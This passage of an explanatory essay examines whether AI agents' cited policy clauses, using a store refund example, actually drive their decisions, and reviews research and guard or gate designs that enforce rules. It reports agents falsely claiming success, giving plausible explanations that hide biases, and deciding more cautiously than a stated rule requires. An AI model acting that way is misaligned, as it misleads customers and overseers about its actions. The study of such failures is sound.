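| Invented clause | The agent cites a "clause 4.9" that bars returns of kitchen goods. | Yes, if the store publishes its policy with numbered clauses. |
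| Outdated or wrong version | The agent applies the 30-day limit to an order from when the limit was 60 days. | Only if the notice gives the version and she can find the one that covers her order. |
| Missed exception | The agent cites clause 4.1 and overlooks clause 4.2. | Not from the notice alone. She would have to read the rest of the policy. |
| Misread fact | The agent counts the 30 days from dispatch instead of delivery. | Yes, if the notice gives the date and she knows the right one. |
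| Sound clause, wrong outcome | The notice gives a return on day 20, cites clause 4.1 and refuses. | Yes, if the notice includes the facts. |

An invented clause is easy to detect only if the agent has to identify it precisely. Sam's email described a rule without a number or a link, and eWeek reports that users believed it. To disprove it, they would have had to read all of Cursor's terms and find that the rule was missing.

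There is little evidence on whether AI agents cite outdated clauses. ModerationBench and InsLogicBench each give the model a single policy text for a case, so a model cannot choose the wrong version. Air Canada's chatbot may have repeated an old rule, misread the current one or made one up. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal could not have determined which of these happened.

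Missed exceptions are better documented, and they are harder for the customer to spot because the notice contains only the clause the agent applied. Policies with several layers of conditions make them more likely. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, generated policies with one, two or three levels of "if" and "otherwise". In the versions with the most tasks, Qwen-3-32B succeeded 71% of the time with one level and 11% with three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 47% to zero. Both models are old by now. In a simple example from the same paper, an airline agent looked up a passenger, saw that he was a silver member and charged him $50 for a checked bag, although the policy gave silver members free bags.

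The customer can correct a misread fact if the notice states it and she knows it firsthand, as she does the delivery date. She cannot correct a fact that appears only in the store's files, such as returns that belong to a stranger's account. She also cannot see that the agent failed to look something up. *MANTRA* (2026) analysed 10,895 failed checks on whether agents had followed their instructions. In 76% of them, the agent had skipped a required step. Agents seldom took the right steps in the wrong order. An agent that never opened the store's message log would send the kettle customer the same refusal as one that read her message and overlooked clause 4.2.

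Sometimes the agent has no access to the deciding fact. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes 60 risky cases in which a request looked acceptable but broke company policy because of information the model could not see. The models broke the policy in 54 to 59 of them. Requiring agents to cite evidence could help if they had to name a source for each condition of the clause, because they would have to leave a blank wherever they had no source. The customer could see those blanks too if the store included them in the notice.

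When an agent cites the right clause but gives the wrong outcome, the error should be the easiest kind to spot, because the notice contradicts itself. But a notice can also be consistent and not match what the software did. In a case from *OfficePrism* (2026), a user asked an agent to turn off an automatic email reply. The agent chose the right account but stored text in a true-or-false field, and the software treated any text as "on". The agent then reported success and quoted the stored value and the update time as evidence. The store's agent could similarly grant the refund under clause 4.2 without the payment going through, and the customer would find out only when the money didn't arrive.

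## Did the cited clause influence the decision?

The kettle customer can look up clause 4.1 and count the days since delivery, but she cannot tell from the notice whether the agent refused because she was late. Wallat and colleagues would call the agent's citation correct, but it is faithful only if the agent relied on the clause. Researchers use counterfactual tests to find out whether a model relied on what it cites. They have found models citing sources they did not use and leaving out factors that changed their decisions. They have also found that a model's explanations usually help others predict what it will do.

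### Copying four words into the wrong source

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding irrelevant text should not change which source a model cites, as long as its answer stays the same. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated their test with smaller models and a stricter comparison. ("RAG" is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a search has found.) The test is called the planting probe and has three steps:

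1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of those sentences and add them to a passage that the sentence did not cite. The passage it did cite stays where it was.
3. The model answers the question again, and the researchers check whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.

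In one case, the question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon unrelated to the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

On two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% and 14.8% of sentences. It moved for 9.1% on another Wikipedia set and 2.9% on questions based on other web pages. A rate measured on one kind of document may therefore not hold for another, such as a returns policy.

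Khan and Bhuyan also worked out how often the model would have cited the same passage without the copied words. In the main test it never did, so the copied words explain why the citations moved. In another test, they added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Between 79% and 90% of the new answers cited that passage, but every answer without the added words cited it too, so the added words cannot account for those rates. Wallat and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, reported rates of up to 57% for Command R+, a much larger model. They did not make this comparison and left out answers that did not repeat the original statement, so the two sets of figures are hard to compare.

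Training a model to get answers right did not make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. Two had about the same rate of moved citations as the original model, and the third was slightly worse on the web pages. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more. This result makes sense because an agent earned the full reward for a correct answer even if it cited the wrong passage. A store that trains its agent only on whether refunds were correct should expect the same problem.

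The finding is limited to four models of about 7 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards, answering factual questions from passages that someone else had chosen. Khan and Bhuyan also note that a citation may have moved because the model was following instructions. It had been told to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage now contained some of the words in the answer. Even if so, the model chose its source by matching words rather than by what the passage meant.

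The planting probe shows how a model picks a citation, but not why it reached its answer. If an engineer pasted a phrase about late returns into clause 4.3 and the refund agent began citing that clause, she would know its citations are unreliable. To find out why the agent refused the refund, she would have to change the facts of the case and see whether it still refused.

### Factors that explanations leave out

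Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, did this for decisions about people. They looked for what they call unverbalized biases. A factor is an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions:

- Changing the factor shifts the model's decisions in one direction more often than chance would explain.
- When the decision changes, the model cites the factor as a reason in no more than 30% of its responses.

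"Bias" here means only a systematic shift. A factor the model doesn't mention may be legitimate, so someone still has to judge whether it should count.

The researchers had a language model read a few applications and suggest factors that might matter. For each factor, it then rewrote the applications in two versions, for example one suggesting a male applicant and the other a female applicant. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, made a decision on each version and explained it. The tests used 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications.

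Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Its explanation for the rejection was that the debt-to-income ratio, which compares what the applicant owes with what they earn, was an insurmountable problem. Its explanation for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason, and anyone who read just one of them would have seen a sensible argument based on accurate figures.

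A model can give different answers to the same application on different runs, so a single pair of applications proves little. But across the 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with a majority religion. When the decision changed, only 12.4% of the model's responses cited religion.

For a lender that decides 10,000 applications, a gap of that size would mean about 370 more approvals if every applicant belonged to a minority religion than if none did. Most decisions would be the same either way, and in those cases the debt ratio may well have been the real reason. But a rejected applicant cannot tell whether a different religion would have changed her result. A model's own explanation would therefore be an unreliable basis for the notice that Regulation B requires.

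Arcuschin and colleagues found other factors that influenced decisions but that the explanations usually left out. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women. Three models were more likely to approve a loan if the applicant seemed proficient in English, and two of those also favoured a formal tone. Training a model to reason at length made little difference. On loans, one model trained this way had as many unstated biases as a related model that wasn't.

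The method can miss a bias because it counts a factor as mentioned even if the model writes that it was irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, called an applicant's background "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background had influenced the decision anyway, the method would miss it. The method can also raise false alarms if a rewritten application changes more than the intended factor. The researchers discarded 42% of the candidate factors for this reason, though some faulty rewrites probably remained. To test the method, they instructed a model to apply certain biases without admitting them, and the method caught 85% of them.

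### Explanations that help predict decisions

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's stated reasons have some value, even though the results so far might suggest otherwise. It argues that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If the refund agent says it refused the kettle because the return was late, an observer should expect it to accept the same kettle on day 20.

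They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In most of them, the two cases differed in no more than two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. Five other models saw the first decision and tried to predict the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the improvement with a score they call normalized simulatability gain:

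gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an observer predicts the refund agent's decisions on 100 variations of the kettle request. Knowing only that the agent refused the original, she gets 80 right. After reading its explanation, she gets 85 right. The gain is (0.85 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80), or 0.25, which means the explanation removed a quarter of her mistakes. The gain would be 1 if the explanation removed all of them and 0 if it removed none.

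The gain can also be negative. If the risk flag had caused the refusal, an observer who believed lateness was the reason would wrongly predict refunds for early returns. If she got only 70 right, the gain would be (0.70 − 0.80) ÷ 0.20, or −0.5.

All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% to 36.5%. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The score cannot always reach 100%, because some models give different answers when they see the same case again. The researchers estimated that Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, could have reached at most 77.8%.

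Any sensible explanation of the case might produce these gains. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family. The models' own explanations did better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the family. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack. However, the other models' explanations still produced most of the gain. The GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. Much of an explanation's usefulness may therefore come from describing how any competent model would decide.

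Some explanations were badly misleading. Depending on the model, all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading 5% to 15% of the explanations. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

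GPT-5.2's principle applies to both versions because it doesn't mention who is on the road. In Schauer's terms, the principle was a commitment, but the model neither followed it nor openly dropped it. A store whose agent behaved like this would treat similar customers differently while giving each a plausible reason, and it would find out only by comparing their cases.

The two studies are compatible, because an explanation can help predict most of a model's decisions and still leave out a factor that changes about four in a hundred. Their methods also differed. Arcuschin and colleagues searched for factors that models would leave unmentioned, while Mayne and colleagues used whatever features happened to differ between real cases. In Mayne and colleagues' income task, the misleading explanations were more common when someone's education or occupation changed than when their sex or race did.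 This looks more like difficulty describing a complicated judgment than an attempt to hide prejudice.

A company can use an average gain to judge whether its agent's explanations are generally informative, but the average is less useful to a customer who needs to know whether her own explanation is one of the misleading ones. The average gain also ranged from 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes to 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. If explanations are least helpful where the standards are least definite, a reason given under a vague clause, such as clause 4.3 on misuse, probably deserves less trust than one given under a fixed deadline.

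People may also gain less from explanations than models do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some volunteers changed a correct prediction after reading a persuasive detail that turned out to be irrelevant. The group was small and GPT-4 is an old model. Still, a customer who reads a fluent explanation of a refusal may well become more confident that she understands the decision without understanding it much better.

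### Stating a rule and then breaking it

In the studies above, the explanation looked sound, and the problem became visible only when someone changed the case. An agent can also state a rule correctly and then make a decision that contradicts it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) studied this in poker, where a program can check each step.

The agents received a rule based on two numbers. Equity is the player's estimated chance of winning the hand, and pot odds are the cost of staying in as a share of the pot including that payment. The rule was to fold if equity was lower than the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 higher, and otherwise call (match the current bet). Before each decision, the agent had to write down both numbers and restate the rule.

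In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule required a raise because 0.42 is well above 0.217, and it has no exception for marginal hands. The agent called instead, explaining that its hand's "marginal strength" did not justify raising.

Haiku made this kind of mistake in 218 of 1,928 decisions, or 11.3%. All but one of these mistakes were more cautious than the rule required. If Haiku had just been bad at comparing numbers, it should have erred in both directions. Wang then told it to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of its hand, and the rate fell from 13.9% to 6.8% in a side-by-side test. The rate also varied by model, and was only 3.1% for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

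The agents almost always carried out the decision they had announced. Haiku's action differed from its stated decision in 0.7% of cases. An earlier method, which inferred the decision from phrases in the agent's reasoning, put the figure at 26.4%. Most of those apparent mismatches came from misreading sentences in which the agent had considered several moves. A store that wants to compare its agent's stated decisions with its actions should therefore have the agent record the decision in a separate field.

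The refund agent could make the same kind of mistake. It might record that a return arrived on day 28, restate the 30-day limit correctly, and still refuse the refund because the customer had "left it very late". This error is visible in the decision record, unlike the influence of a hidden flag, and a program could catch it by comparing 28 with 30. The remark about lateness may even be the most faithful part of the notice, because it states what overrode the clause. A program can't check clause 4.3 this way unless the store first defines misuse.

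Wang supplied the rule and told the agents to repeat it, so the experiment does not show how an agent behaves when it has to find the right rule itself. Poker may also encourage more caution than customer service does. A store's agent could instead err toward accommodating customers and grant refunds that the policy forbids.

### Do people do any better?

People are often wrong about their own reasons, so it may seem unfair to expect more of software. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected much of the classic evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and picked the one they thought best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

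Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only heard about such a situation guessed much the same reasons as the people in it gave. They concluded that people often explain their behaviour using common beliefs about its causes, not by observing their own thoughts. Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison when they swapped explanations between models, but the models had a small advantage in explaining themselves. The tasks were too different to show that models know themselves better than people do. Critics of Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper have objected that its experiments used influences that hardly anyone would suspect, and that people may report their reasons more accurately when they work through a problem deliberately.

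Judges deliberate, but their written reasons can be unfaithful too. In experiments with judges in China, John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li (2019, *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*) found that considerations that should have had no legal weight influenced decisions, and that the judges justified the results with ordinary legal arguments. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges an appeal in an international criminal case. Legally irrelevant facts about the defendant affected the judges' decisions, while the precedent had no detectable effect. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention those facts.

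This evidence weakens the case that unfaithful reasons are a defect specific to AI. A store that replaced its agent with employees would not automatically get faithful reasons. If it kept the agent and had employees write the notices, the reasons might be even less faithful, because the employees would be explaining a decision they had not made.

There are still good reasons to ask more of an agent than of a person. A large organisation employs many people, whose differing leanings may partly cancel out, whereas one model may decide every case with the same leaning. An agent is also easier to test. Researchers have to give different versions of a case to different judges, which can show that a fact influenced the group but not that it influenced a particular judge. A store can run its agent on both versions of a single customer's case as many times as it likes. When a store can check for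 influence this easily, the fact that people also rationalize is a weak excuse for not checking.

### Tests on laws, contracts and refund policies

Few of these experiments asked a model to apply a numbered clause. An unstated factor can more easily influence a loan decision than a decision under a 30-day limit, so the rates above probably do not apply to simple refund rules. Several recent studies are more similar to the kettle case.

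*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested whether a model's legal verdicts depend on the rule it cites. The researchers told seven models to name the rule they relied on, then changed the rule in the question and kept the facts the same. For example, a model might decide whether prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It would then decide the same facts under Article 3, which forbids torture and inhuman treatment.

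The correct verdict may be the same under both rules, so the most useful results come from cases where it differs. The researchers had 12 such cases involving non-disclosure agreements, in which the model had to decide whether the agreement imposed a particular obligation. When they asked about a different obligation, the verdict should have changed in all 12 cases, but it changed in only 50.0% to 66.7% of them, depending on the model. Yet in the full set of agreements, the models named the obligation they were asked about in 70% to 100% of their responses.

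So naming a rule is weak evidence that the verdict depended on it. But the experiment cannot show that the models ignored the obligations. A model could also give the same verdict twice if it considered both obligations but misread the agreement, and mistakes were common, with accuracy between 57.7% and 76.7%. The swap changed the question as well as the rule. A changed verdict doesn't prove that the rule mattered either, because in the human rights cases, rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts.

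Another of their tests replaced the name of a precedent in a court opinion with "Doe v. Roe". The models rarely changed their answers, and some never did. The rest of the opinion was still there, though, and may have contained everything needed to answer. Similarly, renumbering clause 4.1 as 9.7 should not affect a refund. To test whether the clause matters, the store has to change what the clause requires, for example by extending the limit from 30 days to 40.

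The style of a safety policy can change a model's verdict even when the policy's meaning stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model that judged an agent's republishing of copyrighted public-health material safe three times out of three. Given the same policy in a different style, the model found the same conduct unsafe and cited a rule against sharing private or confidential information. It gave a policy-based reason for each verdict, but neither reason revealed that the policy's style had made the difference. This is one selected example, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

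Better training may help if it targets the reasoning and not just the answer. *JPO* (2026), a study of criminal judgments, compared two versions of a model, one trained on explanations that reasoned forward from the facts and the other on explanations that started from the answer. Legal experts changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 cases, and the study checked whether the model changed the article it cited, the charge or the sentence as the law required. The version trained on forward reasoning responded to the changed facts much more consistently.

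The study closest to the kettle case concerns refunds and similar claims. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy, a request and three similar past cases. In one example, a customer had bought a computer game nine days earlier and played it for three hours. She wanted a refund because an update had removed a feature the shop had advertised. The policy guaranteed refunds only to customers who had played for less than two hours, but its second rule allowed the shop to consider other requests.

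DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved this request in one of six attempts when given no past cases. When given three past cases marked as denied, it never approved the request. When the researchers changed only those three marks to "approve", the model approved the request all six times.

In a test of 65 close requests under the researchers' paraphrases of nine real policies, the models saw past cases that were near-copies of the request. Changing the recorded outcomes of those cases raised approvals by 41.7 percentage points for DeepSeek and 32.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. When DeepSeek saw near-copies of a different request instead, the effect was only about 9 points. In a similar test, the effect was close to zero on requests that DeepSeek always refused without past cases.

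The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When Yao and colleagues removed the recorded outcomes, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26.2 points lower after it saw cases that deserved approval than after it saw cases that deserved refusal, possibly because a borderline request looks weaker beside stronger ones. The effect was about the same size whether human reviewers would have approved or refused the request, so the facts were not simply helping the model reach the right answer.

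Where a clause leaves the agent a choice, past cases are a sensible guide. A store that treated one late return leniently has some reason to treat the next one the same way. But if someone recorded an earlier decision wrongly, the mistake can spread to new customers. In one of the computer game approvals, the model's stated reason included "similar past cases" as well as the policy's second rule. If the model had cited only the rule, the citation would still have been correct, because the rule allowed either outcome.

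Clause 4.2 gives the refund agent the same kind of choice. Suppose the agent does consider the unanswered message, but also finds three similar late returns that the store refused last month. It could refuse the kettle refund and cite clause 4.2 accurately, even though it would have granted the refund if the store had approved those three returns. The customer could contest the influence of the earlier cases only if the notice disclosed them along with the clause.

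## Can software make the cited rule control the decision?

An agent can refuse the kettle refund because of a hidden flag and still cite clause 4.1, since the same model makes the decision and writes the reason. Software can separate these jobs. In the strictest designs, the model only helps collect facts, and an ordinary program issues the decision once those facts satisfy a clause. The customer no longer has to trust the model's account of its reasons, but she still has to trust the recorded facts and the code written to apply the clause.

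### Fields, look-ups and second models

The weakest design makes the agent name a clause in a required field for each decision. This ensures only that the agent names a clause, which it can do after deciding on other grounds. *ZORO* (2026) describes a tool that requires coding agents to cite the relevant project rules for every step of a plan, but the tool also has a separate layer that restricts what the agents do.

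A program can also compare the cited clause's number and version with the policy that applied to the order, and reject the decision if they don't match. This would catch invented and outdated clauses, but the kettle refusal would pass, because clause 4.1 is real and current.

A store could have a second model check whether the evidence supports the clause. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a version of this on customer-service tasks, using a second model to check each action that would change the company's data. If that model rejects an action, it advises the agent on how to correct it. A second model that read the store's log might pick up the customer's message of day 28, or it might only confirm that 34 is more than 30. *Position* (2026), which argues for combining models with formal logic, says that a model acting as judge can offer only a probability of being right, and that even strong judges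 approve too many bad answers to keep violations below 1%. The risk flag may also sway the second model if it has access to it.

### Checking a reply against formal rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a check in which models translate and a logic program judges. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a company uploads a document such as a returns policy, and the software turns it into if-then rules about named variables. In one example, anyone who works full-time and has been employed for more than 12 months is eligible for parental leave. When a chatbot answers a question about leave, the check has two steps:

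1. Several language models separately translate the question and the answer into values for the variables, such as "full-time: yes" and "months employed: 18". If too few of them agree, the software reports that the text is ambiguous.
2. A solver, a program that works by logic and does not predict text, determines whether the answer follows from the rules and those values.

AWS describes the second step as mathematically sound but acknowledges that the first may contain errors. If the answer is correct, the software lists the rules that prove it, each with an identifier, and the policy version. Because the software writes this citation, the chatbot cannot invent a clause in it.

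The solver can also report that an answer is right in some circumstances and wrong in others. Suppose the store's formal rules include clauses 4.1 and 4.2, and the translated facts show only that the kettle is late. If the agent replied that no refund was possible, the solver would return a scenario in which the store had caused the delay and the reply was wrong. The customer could not spot this missed exception from her notice. But if the formal rules left out clause 4.2, the solver would report the same reply as valid.

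The check also takes its facts from the text it receives and does not look them up in the store's records. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says they can hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". The check might approve this if no variable records whether the note is genuine. AWS's launch announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), gives only an upper limit for accuracy, so the check could be much less accurate on a particular returns policy.

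AWS's Automated Reasoning checks do not block bad answers. According to *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, they return findings for the company's own application to handle. With some settings, a developer who forgets to tag the text gets no check and no error message. AWS recommends sending a faulty answer back to the model with the rule it broke, and repeating this up to a set limit, typically two to five rounds. This probably makes answers more accurate, but it also gives an agent that has already settled on a refusal several chances to find a reason that passes.

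### Blocking the action

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes guards built by IBM researchers that can stop an agent from acting. A language model reads the policy and links each rule to the tools it governs, such as the one that cancels flights. The model writes examples of requests that follow or break the rule, turns them into tests, and revises the guard's code until the code passes or the model runs out of attempts. Staff can review the rules and the code. Once the agent is in use, the code runs before each tool does, and can read the agent's request, the conversation and the company's records. If the request breaks a rule, the agent gets an explanation and has to reconsider.

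The researchers tried the guards on 22 airline tasks from τ-bench in which the customer asked for something the policy forbids. The agent's success rate rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks it got right in all ten attempts rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. The guards were imperfect, and the best code passed 82% of 61 hand-written tests when people had linked the rules to the tools and 75% when a model had. According to Langflow's *Policies (Beta)*, developers can now add these guards to agents they build in Langflow.

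A guard runs only when the agent tries to use a tool. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge that their guards miss an agent that fails to take an action the policy requires. This error matters for the kettle customer because refusing a refund needs no tool, so the agent could refuse her even on day 20 without setting off a guard. To prevent this, the store would have to make the agent send every refusal through a tool with its own conditions.

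In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) made the guard more reliable. They wrote parts of τ²'s retail, airline and telecom policies in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that the guard decides exactly as those formal rules require. It blocks an action if no rule permits it or if a required fact is missing. It takes its facts from the company's systems, so a planted note claiming that the customer has approved a charge doesn't count as approval. Five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden changes without the guard and none with it.

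These results depend on what the rules cover. A model that judged the conversations against the full written policy flagged 9.7% of them without the guard and 5.6% with it. The judge made mistakes, but it also checked for breaches of requirements that the Lean rules left out. Sankar and colleagues state that their guarantee covers the actions an agent can take, not its reasoning.

Code can enforce much of a typical policy. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed the security and safety requirements in three sets of agent tests, including τ². They judged that code could enforce 74% of the requirements, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks. For example, a simple check can stop an airline agent from cancelling a flight that has already departed.

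### Letting code work out the answer

A guard approves or blocks what a model proposes. A city-owned tourism company went further and had a program produce the answer. Its prices depend on factors such as the season, the customer's age and the size of the group, which makes them hard for a model to calculate alone. *PricingLogic* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that models became much less accurate at pricing tours when several discounts interacted.

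*Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, in which each pricing policy is a tree of conditions with one price at the end of each path. A model reads the order, usually a screenshot of a chat, and fills in a form. A program then discards every policy that does not cover the customer or the travel dates. A model chooses a path through the remaining policies and points to the words in the order that support its choice. Finally, code takes the price from the end of the path and calculates the total. Staff can correct the form, the policy or the path.

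The company processed 3,960 orders in six months. Zhang and colleagues checked 2,598 prices and found no errors in units or arithmetic, but 14.8% of the unit prices did not match the company's records. Some mismatches came from garbled text in the screenshots. In other cases, the customer qualified for a discount because of something the order did not mention, such as a military ID. The sample was also favourable because it left out orders in which staff had changed the items or the policy. Staff edited the items in 47.9% of all screenshot orders, mainly because the trip had changed or the order was incomplete.

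A refund system built this way would not miscount the days, and it would not apply an expired clause as long as staff kept the policy dates current. It could still wrongly refuse a refund for the kettle if the model chose the path for late returns that were not the store's fault.

### Routes, a ledger and a gate

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, published in October, put the whole decision behind a program of this kind. Their system checks records against an organisation's requirements. In their main example, a company investigates a report of a software flaw if the report has a description and either of two things:

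- a severity rating and a security advisory that a curator has reviewed
- a link to a published security advisory

Each combination that is enough to justify a conclusion is a route. An agent that finds no curator's review can go wrong in two ways. It can accept the report anyway, or it can give up without checking for a link. PRIME addresses both errors in five steps:

1. **Commit.** A person or a model writes down the routes to every conclusion before any checking starts. The program stores a digital fingerprint of them and only then allows checks, so a failed check cannot lead anyone to rewrite the requirements.
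2. **Record.** The agent chooses which checks to run. A program separate from the agent enters the results in a ledger, which marks each condition as true, false or unknown.
3. **Gate.** When the agent asks to report a conclusion, the program refuses unless the ledger shows a completed route. The program also writes the answer, using fixed templates that list the conclusion and the checks behind it.
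4. **Guide.** The program tells the agent which unchecked conditions could still justify a stronger conclusion with the tool calls it has left.
5. **Complete.** If the agent stops too early, the program can run the remaining checks itself.

PRIME ranks conclusions by strength. "Ready for investigation", for example, is stronger than "has a description". If z is the ledger, the rule for what the program may report is:

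Auth(z) = all conclusions c for which z establishes every condition of some route to c, or to a conclusion stronger than c

Suppose the ledger shows that the report has a description and a severity rating but no curator's review, and that nobody has checked for a link. The first route has failed and the second is incomplete, so the program will not accept the report and will direct the agent to check for a link.

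The routes and the ledger also give a reviewer a ground that the decider fixed before announcing the outcome, as the *Chenery* rule requires. Anyone who has both can check the decision without rerunning the agent or asking it to explain itself.

### What the gate proves and what it assumes

Khosravi and Huo prove that no behaviour by the agent can get a conclusion past the gate without a completed route. The proof holds for any model and any prompt. It does not establish that the conclusion is true, and a second theorem sets out where errors can still come from:

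P(user sees an unjustified conclusion) ≤ P(wrong rules) + P(wrong observation) + P(gate lets it through) + P(template misstates it)

The first theorem makes the last two terms zero, assuming the program records results faithfully and the templates express only the permitted conclusions. The remaining errors come from the rules or the observations, which people can test separately. They can't do that when a model reads the policy, finds the facts and decides all at once.

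The researchers tested PRIME on 480 tasks built from public records on software flaws, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. Each task had three possible conclusions. An agent scored 33.3, 66.7 or 100 depending on the strongest justified conclusion it reported, or zero if it reported none. Most tests used Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, with 20 tool calls per task.

| Setup | Tasks with an unjustified conclusion | Average score |
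|---|---|---|
| Agent with tools only | 13.0% | 17.9 |
| Agent shown the routes and its own ledger | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| Gate added | 0% | 30.1 |
| Gate and guidance | 0% | 45.5 |
| Gate, guidance and completion | 0% | 59.2 |

Showing the agent the requirements doubled the rate of unjustified conclusions. In tasks that had a justified conclusion, the agent that saw the requirements reached a conclusion 99.0% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the agent that didn't, so it had more chances to overstate. In 67 cases it reported a conclusion even though its ledger recorded a failed check on every route. These results are a strong argument against relying on a clause field and a copy of the policy in the agent's instructions.

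The theorems guaranteed the zeros, because the researchers used the same routes to run the gate and to mark the answers, and every check returned the true value. The 26.7% is not an everyday error rate, because the researchers designed a requirement to fail in 41.5% of the tasks.

In the test, the gate alone lowered the score from 38.0 to 30.1, because the agent tended to stop at the first conclusion the gate allowed. Adding guidance and completion raised the score to 59.2, the highest possible on these tasks. But a simple script that ran the checks without a model also scored 59.2, so the model adds nothing when a program already has the location of every fact. The model did help when there were three possible places to look for each fact and few tool calls available. Under those conditions, PRIME scored 51.5, compared with 40.3 for a script that tried the places in order.

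Two further experiments tested the assumptions behind the gate. In the first, a model had to read text to judge some of the evidence in 240 tasks. PRIME reported an unjustified conclusion in 4.6% of them, compared with 4.2% for an agent with the same information but no gate. About one in ten of the judgments entered in the ledger was wrong, and the gate accepted them as facts. When the program required a second judgment that agreed with the first, unjustified conclusions fell to 0.8%, but the average score also fell, from 57.5 to 55.1.

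The other experiment tested the rules. A model turned the US regulation on reporting clinical trial results into routes, and a script applied them to 1,999 registered trials. When checked against an independent tracker of overdue results, 70 of the conclusions (3.5%) were too strong. In 55 of these, someone had filed a kind of certification that can extend the deadline, an exception the model had left out of the routes. A store that coded clause 4.1 and forgot clause 4.2 would make the same kind of mistake, and the gate would enforce it on every customer.

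### The kettle refund through a gate

To put the kettle refund through a gate like PRIME's, the store would first list the conditions that its clauses depend on, and decide how to settle each one:

- The goods are unopened. Staff inspect them, or accept the customer's photograph.
- The customer returned them within 30 days of delivery. A program compares the dates.
- The store's own error caused the delay. A program searches the message log, then a person or a model judges what the messages show.
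- The store chooses to accept a late return. Whoever has that authority records the choice and the reason for it.

It would then fix the routes:

| Outcome | Clause | What the ledger must show |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 4.1 | Unopened, and returned within 30 days |
| Refund | 4.2 | Unopened and late, the store's error caused the delay, and the store chose to accept |
| Refusal | 4.1 | Opened |
| Refusal | 4.1 and 4.2 | Late, and the store's error did not cause the delay |
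| Refusal | 4.2 | Late, the store's error caused the delay, and the store chose to refuse |

Clause 4.3 is missing from the table because it would need a route of its own, and the store has not defined misuse.

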